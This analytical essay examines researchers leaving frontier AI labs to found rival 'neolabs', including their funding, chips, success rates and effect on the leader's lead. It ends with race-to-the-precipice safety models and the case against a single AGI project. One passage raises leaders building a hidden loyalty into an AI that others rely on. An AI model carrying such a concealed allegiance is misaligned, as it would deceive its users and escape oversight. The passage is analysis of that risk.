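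Murati's case is harder to classify. Fletcher and Khan connect her departure with the crisis of November 2023 and say that those who left afterwards were closest to the cautious side of OpenAI. The people involved gave other reasons at the time. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quotes Murati as wanting to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". Schulman, who became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when he left OpenAI that its leaders had been very committed to research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. Departing executives have reasons to be polite, so these statements don't rule out a dispute. But three members of the founding team later returned to OpenAI, which would be odd if its approach to safety had driven them out.

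Silver left Google DeepMind with views that differ from the language-model approach that dominates the industry. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and he argued that this ties them to human knowledge. He favours reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. AlphaGo, which he helped to build, became better at the game of Go than any human player, and one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to human experts. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reports no quarrel, and DeepMind praised him when he left. There is no public evidence that he asked DeepMind for something and it refused.

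Leaving LeCun aside, no dispute is on record for the other four. Fedus wanted to automate science. Zelikman left xAI to lead a team that also includes people from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Humans& Startup Reflects Rise of Elite AI Neolabs*. Reflection AI's founders came from DeepMind to pursue superintelligence and an open model. Dean and his three co-founders announced Discovery Loop on the day Alphabet, Google's parent company, reorganised its AI division. Under Klepper and Thompson's theory, the founders may have lost influence in that reorganisation, but Alphabet also invested in the new company, which suggests a fairly friendly parting.

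Some investors told CNBC, according to in.gr, that the race to lead in AI pushes large developers towards quick commercial results and leaves less room for experimental research. If so, this would explain most of these departures, and many founders who seem to have left for an opportunity may also have disagreed with their employer's priorities. However, these investors were partly explaining their own investments, and a founder who left out of frustration over research can attract other investors more easily than one who left to get rich.

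DeepMind's share of the founders is also a reason to doubt that safety disputes drive most departures. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs it compares combined, even though OpenAI's quarrels over safety have been more public. DeepMind is older and has had longer to lose people, but it also resembles the parent companies in Klepper and Thompson's data, which were often declining when staff left. In June 2026 its models no longer held the top places in rankings, according to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026).

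Of the eight labs, only SSI clearly came out of dissent over safety. If disagreement about research direction counts as dissent too, the number rises to two or three, depending on how much weight Silver's public views deserve. It rises to four if Murati's group also left partly over OpenAI's decisions.

### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that making language models larger would produce human-level intelligence. He clashed with Meta's leadership over research direction, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. In June 2025 Meta appointed Alexandr Wang, the founder of a company that supplied training data, as its chief AI officer. LeCun left about seven months later. Klepper and Thompson's theory predicts this sequence, in which an employee with firm views gets a new boss from outside and then leaves.

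He qualifies as a dissenter because the term covers disagreement about strategy as well as safety. But his case does little to support the argument's conclusion. Meta was not the leading developer, so it had no lead for him to take, and it planned to work with his new company. AMI Labs also trains its systems mainly on visual data, so that they can predict how a situation will develop and what an action will cause, rather than trying to build a better version of the leaders' models.

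If LeCun is right about language models, AMI Labs could make a lead in them worth much less without passing OpenAI or Anthropic on the usual tests. Engineers who left disk drive companies to make smaller drives threatened their old employers in a similar way. If he is wrong, AMI Labs may do useful work in robotics without changing the frontier. Either way, its scores on general benchmarks would be a poor measure of its success. LeCun's case is therefore better treated as evidence that strategic disputes produce new companies, and left out of the rate at which such companies reach the general frontier.

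### Chips, money and data

A single training run for a frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025, and Axios expected the price to approach $1 billion soon. Developers must also pay for preliminary experiments and failed runs.

The eight companies in the table have together raised about $16 billion, roughly a ninth of what Anthropic had raised by the middle of 2026. SSI has raised $8 billion in total, while Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 alone. Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT came out. SSI alone has now raised more than that, but the cost of competing at the frontier has grown faster than the funding available to new labs.

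Money also doesn't guarantee chips. Radical Ventures thinks the real constraint is now guaranteed access to computing over several years. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) explains that large developers buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and that Google designs its own. But a neolab has few customers to serve, so it can use most of its chips for research. It can also take investment from Nvidia, which backs more model developers than any venture capital firm does and so has some say in which breakaways get a serious chance.

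This obstacle may be shrinking. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* reports that chip rental rates were falling in December 2026, and that the chief executive of Luma AI called the change a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Lower rates make it easier to start a frontier developer, but not necessarily to catch the leaders, who rent chips too.

A new lab also has to buy chips before it has revenue, so until it has a product it depends on investors for every purchase. Sutskever told an interviewer that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them, and he promised neither a product nor revenue. Anthropic escaped this dependence by selling a coding assistant. A company that refuses to sell anything until it has solved safety can't do that, so it needs especially patient investors.

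Selling a product early is also risky, because a frontier developer may release a better one. Radical Ventures gives the example of Magic and Poolside, two start-ups whose coding tools competed with larger developers' Codex and Claude Code.

Axios also lists access to data among the incumbents' advantages. General training data seems to be the lesser problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes pretraining the model on tens of trillions of tokens, the small units into which models divide text and other data. For Inkling 2 Small, the lab used hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, some of them synthetic. Records of how people use a model are probably harder to replace. An established developer can see every day which requests its models handle badly. Thinking Machines tested early versions of its model, under the name Fledge-Alpha, to see how they handled developers' real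 tasks, but this is a much narrower source of the same information.

### Founders who went back

Investors in a company with no product are largely paying for its founders. Leonis found that a neolab's valuation depends on who runs it, who has agreed to join and how eager other investors seem. When an incumbent hires away one of the founders, the neolab therefore loses that person's skills and has a harder time raising its next round.

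Meta has twice hired a co-founder of a breakaway lab. It tried to buy SSI, failed, and in June 2025 hired Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders. It reportedly also tried to buy Thinking Machines, whose co-founder Andrew Tulloch returned to Meta in October 2025.

Thinking Machines lost more people three months later. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning. Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Metz were co-founders of Thinking Machines, and Schoenholz belonged to the founding team. Zoph and Metz had led the later stages of training for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that made Murati's group attractive to investors. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. On 15 January there were reports that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

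A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the moves were mostly about money. OpenAI was offering "insane packages", and some staff had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product plan. The same person suggested that Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hires, had seen a chance to disrupt the start-up's fundraising. This account comes from one anonymous source, but OpenAI had a clear incentive because Thinking Machines had been discussing a new round at a valuation of $50 billion. In November 2026, ANI still reported the July 2025 valuation of $12 billion, so the larger round may never have closed.

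The company survived the departures and released Inkling six months later. Other breakaways fared worse. Three of the five founders of H Company, a French firm started by former DeepMind staff, left over what they called operational differences. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in 2024 when Google made a deal with the startup. Kyle Kosic left OpenAI to co-found xAI and returned a year later.

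A leader can sometimes undo a departure by paying people to return, but this may not work with dissenters. Fletcher and Khan find that commercially minded people tend to stay at OpenAI or go back to it, while those who focus on safety leave for Anthropic or new companies. SSI fits this pattern so far, since Gross, an investor by background, took Meta's offer and Sutskever stayed. If the pattern holds, recapture is better at breaking up ventures that began as commercial opportunities than ventures that began in protest.

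### Older breakaways

Neolabs are young, so companies with a longer record, such as OpenAI, are a better guide to how often breakaways succeed. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to dominate advanced AI. Sutskever came from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, which later supplied many of OpenAI's other researchers. Most of the founders had never worked at Google, though, so OpenAI was more a response to Google's lead than a breakaway from Google. Anthropic, itself a breakaway from OpenAI, has since had one of its own. In 2026 former Anthropic researchers started Mirendil and were seeking $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Information.

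xAI is the only company founded after Anthropic that has a good claim to have reached the frontier. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after reported disagreements over control and direction, and founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers who included former OpenAI and DeepMind staff. Artificial Analysis put xAI's Grok 4 at the top of its index in July 2025, a little over two years later. By November 2026 xAI was no longer among the companies that could claim to lead.

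xAI shows that a newcomer could still catch up after GPT-4. It says less about what dissenting employees can do. Musk had been OpenAI's main backer rather than a researcher there, five years passed between his exit and the new company, and he could raise money on a scale that almost no departing scientist could match.

At least five other breakaways founded in the years between Anthropic and the neolabs did not get as far. They include Character.AI, H Company, Adept, Mistral and Inflection AI. Ashish Vaswani co-founded Adept after leaving Google, then left to start another company. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

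### The rate of success

One success among these six older companies is a rate of about 17%, but even a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 64%. This sample is also biased, because people remember famous companies and forget those that closed quietly, which makes the rate look too high. But not all six were really competing for the frontier. Leaving out companies like Character.AI, which became known for chatbots that play characters, would raise the rate.

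None of the eight younger companies has reached the frontier so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they have had little time. Anthropic was about three and a quarter years old when it matched GPT-4's score. SSI will reach that age in September 2027 and Thinking Machines in May 2028. Only those two and Reflection AI have had even about two years. If each of the three had a one in five chance of reaching the frontier by now, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of them had.

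Treating all 29 companies in The Economist's count as failures would be misleading, because it would give the newest companies the same weight as those founded up to two years earlier and would include companies that don't want to build a general model. The result would be much harsher. If each company had a one in ten chance of reaching the frontier, the probability of no successes would be only 5%, so the true rate would appear to be below one in ten.

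This record is consistent with a success rate of anywhere from about one in twenty to one in three for well-funded breakaways that aim at the general frontier and survive for several years. Investors seem to agree that success is the exception, since Radical Ventures tells prospective backers that most neolabs will not reach the frontier. No comparable range is possible for companies founded by safety dissenters, because Anthropic and SSI are the only clear cases and it is too early to judge SSI.

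A leading lab has to worry about whether any of its challengers succeeds. SSI, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop could all plausibly produce a general frontier system. If each independently has a one in ten chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. It is somewhat less if a shortage of chips or money would stop all five at once. Only SSI clearly began with a dispute over safety.

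## How much a new rival shortens the leader's lead

A spinoff can reach the frontier without changing the leader's lead if an existing rival stays closer to the leader. The argument's fifth premise therefore requires that the leader end up with a smaller lead than if the dissenters had stayed.

When staff leave to found a rival, their old employer loses their work and may slow down. The new company starts with their tacit knowledge, so it can catch up faster than a company founded by outsiders. It also competes with the leader for investors, chips and customers. All of this tends to shorten the lead. But a leader that sees a rival approaching may also work faster and so protect its lead. Nobody has measured any of these effects at a frontier AI developer, though good research exists on how departures affect other kinds of company.

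### Firms that lost staff to spinoffs

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and traced their founders to their previous firms. A firm was more likely to fail after a member left to found another, and what the founder brought from the old firm made the new one less likely to fail. The size of the effect depended on the founder's rank and how long ago the split happened.

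Phillips argues that senior lawyers who leave take clients, contacts and ways of working with them, and often junior colleagues too. He expected the damage to be worst at first and then to fade as the old firm hired replacements and reassured its clients. He also controlled for other departures at the same rank, so the result suggests that partners leaving to found a firm had an effect beyond that of losing partners in general.

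*Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) used US government employment records to measure how such departures affected revenue at law firms in ten large states over more than ten years. It compared each firm with itself at different times, which removes any permanent differences between firms. Each employee who had left for a new firm in the past five years lowered revenue per employee by $269, or about 0.4%. For an average firm of 85 people, that is a loss of $22,865. Employees who left for established firms caused no significant loss.

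The damage rises steeply with the seniority of the person who leaves, which the averages don't show. Losing an employee to a new firm did no significant damage if the employee earned less than $100,000. It cost an 85-person firm about $193,000 if the employee earned between $100,000 and $300,000, and about $1 million if the employee earned more than that. By my arithmetic, these losses are roughly 4% and 19% of such a firm's revenue.

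Campbell and colleagues calculated revenue by adding up everyone's pay, because law partnerships pay out nearly everything they earn. When a highly paid partner leaves, the total therefore falls by the amount of her pay. But that would happen wherever she went, so it can't explain why only departures to new firms did significant harm. Their explanation is that founders can bring clients and colleagues with them and rebuild what made them productive, whereas an established firm already has its own ways of doing things. The study left out firms that were about to close and firms that lost more than 20 people at one pay level in a year, so it may have missed the worst splits.

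Campbell and colleagues also cite a study of Dutch accounting firms by Wezel, Cattani and Pennings as evidence that departing staff do particular harm to their old firm when they found a competitor.

Economy-wide evidence is more mixed. *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance* (Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl, 2022) tracked the best-paid quarter of staff at each of 30,911 Danish firms from 2000 to 2013. About 397,000 of these people left their firms, 8,299 of them (2%) for a spinoff. When another 1% of a firm's top earners left, wherever they went, the firm's expected survival time fell by about 2%.

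Departures to spinoffs did extra harm mainly when the leavers had worked there a long time. Doubling the leavers' tenure probably shortens the parent's expected survival by about 9%. This estimate assumes that the 13% fall in expected survival reported in the paper applies when tenure rises by a factor of about 2.7, because the model uses the logarithm of tenure. The paper describes the 13% as the effect of each one percent of additional tenure, which is hard to believe. The equivalent figure for doubling tenure is about 16% in industries built on client relationships, such as law and accounting, and 7% in manufacturing. In both groups, the average departure to a spinoff was no worse for the parent's survival than any other departure.

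For sales, by contrast, long tenure did not make departures to spinoffs more damaging, and in some versions of the analysis it was associated with higher sales. Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl suspect that this is because the worst-hit firms had closed and dropped out of the data. They may be right, but the tenure result still depends on which measure of harm one trusts.

Another problem with all these studies is that staff may leave because a firm is already in trouble, as at Olds and Fairchild. The firm's later losses would then partly continue a decline that began before they left. In Denmark, however, growing firms lost more top earners to spinoffs, so trouble at the firm can't be the main explanation there.

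### From law firms to AI developers

Law firms resemble AI developers in that most of their value lies in what a few highly paid people know. The harm from a departure therefore seems likely to rise steeply with seniority at AI developers too. Losing its head of research and the person who had led the training of GPT-3 must have hurt OpenAI more than losing two average employees.

But much of the damage to law firms probably comes from clients who follow their lawyer, and this happens less in AI. A company that used GPT-3 had no personal relationship with the people who trained it, and no reason to follow them to a start-up with nothing to sell. AI developers also depend on huge numbers of chips, which founders can't take with them. In that respect they are more like Danish manufacturers, which suffered no extra damage from an average departure to a spinoff.

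The studies also measure the parent's revenue and survival rather than its lead. Unlike a client, knowledge can move to a new firm without being lost to the old one. When a researcher shows new colleagues how to keep a large training run stable, the old employer's model stays as good as it was. The parent can therefore have excellent revenue and no risk of closing while a spinoff catches up with it. Fairchild, for example, became one of its industry's leaders even after its general manager, Baldwin, left with a group of colleagues to set up a competitor nearby. Gordon Moore recalled that they took Fairchild's manufacturing "recipes" with them.

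What the receiving company gains matters at least as much as what the parent loses. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records to track AI workers moving among over 16,000 US companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the gain was two to three times as large as when they hired from firms that had invested in traditional information technology. It came mainly from hiring people from firms that had few layers of management and experimented quickly. Such firms seem to produce generalists, who understand how the parts of a system fit together.

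That supports the idea that people take AI know-how with them when they leave. But most of the companies in the study use AI rather than build frontier models, so nobody can use its productivity figures to work out how many months of lead a developer would lose. The study also looks at companies that hire AI workers rather than companies started by them.

A leader can replace some of the people it loses. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI workers who change employer increasingly go to the companies that already attract the most recruits. The top tenth of recruiting companies took 73% of them in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. A leader should therefore find it easy to hire, though the new staff may not be as good as those who left.

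In the same data, about 27% of the most central companies in the US network of AI job moves dropped out of that group each year, compared with less than 10% for other kinds of work. The data end in 2022 and cover all AI jobs, including those at banks and retailers, so turnover among frontier developers could be quite different.

### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Gaps are measured in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, which gains 0.1 months on it every month. Some of the leader's staff then leave to found a company that starts 24 months behind the leader but gains 0.75 months on it every month, because the founders already know how to build much of what the leader has built.

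| Months after the split | Existing rival is behind by | Spinoff is behind by | Lead lost because of the spinoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 15 | 0 |
| 18 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 6 | 3.6 |

After two years the leader is six months ahead. Without the split it would have been 9.6 months ahead, so the split has shortened its lead by 3.6 months. For most of those two years the split didn't affect the lead, because the spinoff was still behind the existing rival.

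The spinoff becomes the leader's nearest competitor after about 18.5 months. This is the starting distance between the two followers, 12 months, divided by the difference in how fast they gain on the leader, 0.65 months a month. If the spinoff had gained only 0.3 months a month, it would have needed five years to become the nearest competitor.

If the existing rival had started only three months behind, it would be 0.6 months behind after two years. The spinoff would still be six months behind, so it would not have shortened the leader's lead. The existing rival would draw level after 30 months and the spinoff only after 32. The spinoff is as good a company as in the earlier case and grows just as fast, but the leader had very little lead left for it to reduce.

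The figures so far are for a leader that keeps its normal pace. If losing the staff slows it by 5%, then after two years it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, and its lead over every follower is 1.2 months shorter. In the case with the distant rival, the lead after two years is then 4.8 months, half the 9.6 months it would have been without the split.

The leader's slowdown matters even more when an existing rival starts close behind. After the split, that rival gains 0.15 months on the leader each month instead of 0.1, and draws level after 20 months instead of 30. A split can therefore make a leader with close competitors lose first place to an existing rival. The same would happen if the dissenters had retired instead of founding a company.

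If competition instead makes the leader work 5% faster, the two changes cancel out. Nobody knows whether 5% is a reasonable figure for either change.

The example depends heavily on the spinoff keeping up its pace. Its founders gain quickly at first because they are repeating work that they or their old colleagues have already done, but there is less to repeat as they get closer to the frontier. If the spinoff gained only 0.1 months on the leader each month once it was within ten months, it would be about 9.5 months behind after two years, and the split would have shortened the leader's lead by only about four days.

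On the other hand, the table understates the threat from a spinoff that keeps its pace, because a fast follower covers six months of the leader's progress in less than six months. Two years after the split, the spinoff in the example would need about 3.4 months to reach the capability the leader has then, and the existing rival would need about 8.7. By this measure, the split starts to shorten the lead after about eight months and has shortened it by 5.3 months after two years.

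The comparison with "what would have happened anyway" also depends on what the dissenters would otherwise have done. If the existing rival had hired them and had then gained 0.25 months on the leader each month instead of 0.1, it too would have been six months behind after two years. The leader would have started losing ground immediately, rather than after the 18 months a new company would take to catch up. This alternative is realistic because, according to Campbell and colleagues, the eight who left Shockley first offered themselves as a team to his competitors, and founded Fairchild only after concluding that another established firm might frustrate them in the same way.

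### OpenAI's lead over GPT-4's rivals

OpenAI's longest lead on Epoch AI's index came after Anthropic's founders had left. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, about 27 months after the split, and led the index for 352 days. Losing its head of research did not stop OpenAI from pulling a year ahead. The loss may have slowed OpenAI, but the effect could easily have been too small to notice. A 5% slowdown over those 27 months would have delayed GPT-4 by about six weeks.

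Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024. Without Anthropic, Google would probably have ended it soon afterwards. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released on 14 May 2024 scored 127.1 on the index, against 125.8 for GPT-4. Anthropic therefore shortened GPT-4's lead by 75 days, from 427 to 352. This may overstate Anthropic's effect, since Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro two weeks before Claude 3 Opus came out.

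Anthropic probably took first place from OpenAI about a year before anyone else would have. If we remove Anthropic's models from the index, OpenAI probably stays first until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, with the possible exception of some weeks in the summer of 2024 when scores were very close. OpenAI's improved GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scored slightly higher than the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But OpenAI took first place back from Anthropic in only 40 days, and by then Google was less than a point behind.

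### Seventeen leading models and three companies

Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. Based on the models' scores and release dates, the company in first place changed only about eight times, because OpenAI often replaced its own models. OpenAI held first place for roughly four-fifths of the period. Anthropic led for about 124 days in total, all in 2024, and Google led for about 45 days in 2025.

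Some of these changes may also be measurement error, because Epoch AI records a new leader after any increase in the score, however small. If it counted only statistically significant increases, some of the reigns would be longer.

The lead changed hands four times in 2025, each time between OpenAI and Google. The same models would have taken the lead even if Anthropic had never released a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could have taken first place in February 2026, but OpenAI released a model with a slightly higher score on the same day.

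The size of the lead gives a better idea of how much OpenAI lost because of Anthropic. The table converts gaps in Epoch AI's scores into months, using the trend of 14 points a year.

| Date | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | Best of the others | OpenAI's lead | Lead without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.3 | 147.1 (xAI) | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| December 2025 | 154.7 | 149.6 | 153.4 (Google) | 1.1 months | 1.1 months |
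| June 2026 | 161.3 | 161.0 | 155.1 (Google) | About a week | 5.3 months |

Anthropic did not shorten OpenAI's lead in August or December 2025, because xAI or Google was closer to OpenAI. Anthropic's models were still good enough that most people would consider it a frontier developer.

By June 2026 the position had reversed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and Google's best scored model was more than six points behind. Measuring the gap by date gives a slightly lower figure, since OpenAI had first passed Google's score in early February, a little over four months earlier. So in mid-2026, five and a half years after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic was apparently depriving OpenAI of a lead of four or five months.

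Anthropic's effect on OpenAI's lead may not have lasted long. In September 2026 Anthropic was still the nearest competitor, less than two months behind OpenAI, but by November Google could also claim to lead on some tests. If Google had caught up by then, OpenAI would again have had little or no extra lead without Anthropic.

### What the simple subtraction leaves out

Removing Anthropic's models from a table assumes that nothing else would have changed, which is certainly wrong. The seven founders might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models, or they might have left for Google, where several of them could have been as useful as they were at Anthropic.

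Anthropic has also taken resources from OpenAI's other rivals. Without Anthropic, Google could have used the chips it rents to Anthropic for Gemini, and Amazon would have had more reason to back another competitor. Google might then have been less than five months behind in June 2026. A spinoff that shortens the lead can therefore also slow other companies that would have shortened it.

OpenAI also would not have received all the money that Anthropic raised, because some investors specifically wanted a stake in a competitor to OpenAI. OpenAI probably did lose a good deal of revenue from programmers, who bring in much of Anthropic's income, and that revenue could have paid for more chips. But developers can also raise money from investors, and OpenAI seems to have had little difficulty doing so.

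OpenAI might also have moved more slowly without Anthropic behind it. The release dates fit this idea. Each time a rival took first place in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI took it back within three months, and twice within about three weeks. But companies with several models in preparation will often retake first place this quickly by coincidence.

In one of these cases, competition seems more likely to have affected the timing of a release than the quality of the model. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place. If OpenAI brought the release forward, that restored its public lead without speeding up its research, and the true lead, which includes unreleased models, would have been the same.

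### The rest of the field

OpenAI would have had other competitors even without Anthropic and Google. In June 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6, half a point below Google's best. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9. At the trend rate, Meta was nearly six months behind OpenAI, Alibaba seven and xAI almost eleven.

The gap to Alibaba matches the average lag Epoch AI has measured for Chinese models since 2023. That lag has at times been twice as long, so an American developer could get further ahead than the average. But the average suggests that even if Anthropic, Google and Meta had all vanished in June 2026, OpenAI would have led by about seven months.

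One rival can help others catch up. Anthropic's models gave Chinese companies another good source of outputs to train on, and without Anthropic those companies might have been further behind. But a follower needs only one good model to learn from, and they could have used OpenAI's instead.

xAI's record shows how quickly a rival can move from the front to the back of the group. In August 2025 it was OpenAI's nearest competitor on the index, with a model that matched the score of OpenAI's o3 less than three months after that model came out. Ten months later it was well behind several companies, including Anthropic, that it had been ahead of. Anyone who had calculated the cost of the Anthropic split in 2025 would have said that it was zero and that xAI was the company to worry about.

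### When a split ends a lead

A split is most dangerous to a leader with no close rivals, because such a leader has a long lead to lose and no other developer is about to catch up. Departing staff may then be the only people outside the leader's control who know how to build what it has built. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for the developer closest to unipolarity.

The new company also has to gain on the leader faster than existing rivals do, for long enough to pass them. That is harder if the leader is speeding up, for instance because its AI systems do a growing share of its research. A spinoff that would have closed the gap by 0.75 months each month with the leader at a steady pace doesn't close it at all if the leader becomes 75% faster. The founders' knowledge of how the leader worked when they left also goes out of date more quickly.

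OpenAI had a long lead in 2023, but Google was already close to matching GPT-4, so Anthropic ended OpenAI's year at the top only slightly sooner than Google would have. Anthropic hurt OpenAI's position much more in mid-2026, when Google had fallen behind. This required Anthropic to stay at the frontier until its rivals fell behind, which took considerably longer than reaching the frontier.

In a crowded field, a new company usually adds a competitor without shortening the leader's lead. If a group left OpenAI in late 2026 to found a rival, the rival would have to pass both Anthropic and Google before it reduced OpenAI's lead. Losing the group could do so sooner. A 5% slowdown lasting two years would set OpenAI back 1.2 months, most of its lead over Anthropic in September.

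## Whether a rival founded by dissenters makes AI development safer

A developer that loses its lead to former staff is worse off, but everyone else may not be. People who fear a race think the developer could have used the months of lead it lost to test its models. Others worry more about concentrated power. They think a developer with no close rival is dangerous in itself, and that a company founded by its critics is a useful check on it. The two groups disagree mainly about what a developer would do with a long lead, and about whether a careful company stays careful once it has to compete.

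### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

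A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, which is roughly true of AI developers because they can test each other's public models. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

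For example, a leader with Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If some of its staff leave and found a company that comes within 0.2 of it, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If the new company stays further behind than the existing runner-up and is no more hostile, the chance of disaster stays at 40%. So in this version of the model, a split that doesn't shorten the lead usually does no harm.

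Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 1 |
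|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 75% |

Adding a team raises the risk of disaster in every row, and so does more enmity. The risks are this high mainly because µ is low. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, if teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 12% with two teams and 17% with three.

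However, a third team can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat two others than one.

But a split is unlikely to leave the teams this ignorant, because people who have just left a company know what it can do. If all three teams in the example know everyone's capability, the risk is 17% instead of 3.1%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They think dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the halves could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

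### Careful founders and hostile founders

All teams in this model dislike disasters equally, but we can represent a more careful entrant as one that dislikes them more. If the entrant values a disaster at −1 instead of 0, then by the same comparison as before, the leader can choose a safety level of 2Δ/e. A careful new company 0.2 behind the leader would then allow a safety level of 0.8, while the existing rival, 0.3 behind, allows only 0.6. The new company would therefore not make the leader any less safe, even though it would be the nearest competitor.

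Unfortunately, the founders' reasons for leaving may push the other way. If they think their old bosses can't be trusted with very powerful AI, they will see the old company's success as little better than a disaster. Suppose they have the usual dislike of disasters but e = 1. Even if they are 0.4 behind, further back than the existing rival, the leader can now afford a safety level of only 0.4 instead of 0.6. A hostile split can therefore increase the danger without shortening the lead at all. (Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention different levels only as a possible refinement.)

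Anthropic's founders seem to have been both careful and hostile. They took the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than OpenAI's other executives did, and Dario Amodei did not trust Sam Altman. Nobody can measure which had more effect. Money also affects e, which includes whatever a team's owners lose when a rival wins. Founders with stakes worth billions have more to lose than they did in 2021, even if they bear no grudges.

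The model also assumes that the leader understands the risk perfectly and will use any spare lead to improve safety. Dissenters who leave over safety usually deny this. Suppose instead that a careless incumbent would choose a safety level of 0.5 however far ahead it was, while the people who left would choose 0.8. If competition lowers both figures by 0.1, the expected safety level is 0.4 plus 0.3 times the new company's chance of winning. This exceeds the 0.5 expected without the new company only if that chance is more than one in three.

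That condition is hard to meet, because only a minority of breakaways reach the frontier. But it no longer applies if the newcomer makes the incumbent more careful. If the newcomer's example raised the incumbent from 0.5 to 0.55 and the newcomer stayed at 0.8, the split would make AI safer even if the newcomer never won.

OpenAI's year in the lead with GPT-4 is a rough test of whether a long lead makes a company careful, and the result doesn't look encouraging. Jan Leike resigned over the company's safety culture less than three months after that lead ended. But OpenAI's leaders could see that competitors were catching up, and a developer that felt secure might have behaved better.

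### What a single developer could do

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, asks whether it would be good to merge Western AGI development into one project, in a merger probably led by the US government. Most of the considerations apply in reverse to a split.

They accept that there would be more racing with several projects than with one, but they also expect competition to do some good. A company that wants to look more responsible than its rivals may publish safety research, and has reason to look for faults in the rivals' systems. It may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. And merging the projects might not end racing, because teams within one project could still race each other.

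Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers. Its leaders could also more easily build a hidden loyalty to themselves into an AI that everyone else relied on. A single project could adopt rules against all this, but its leaders could later drop those rules much more easily than they could get rid of a competitor.

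In a similar argument about states, *The Manhattan Trap* argues that even a superintelligent AI that its makers could control would give them so much power at home that democratic checks would probably fail.

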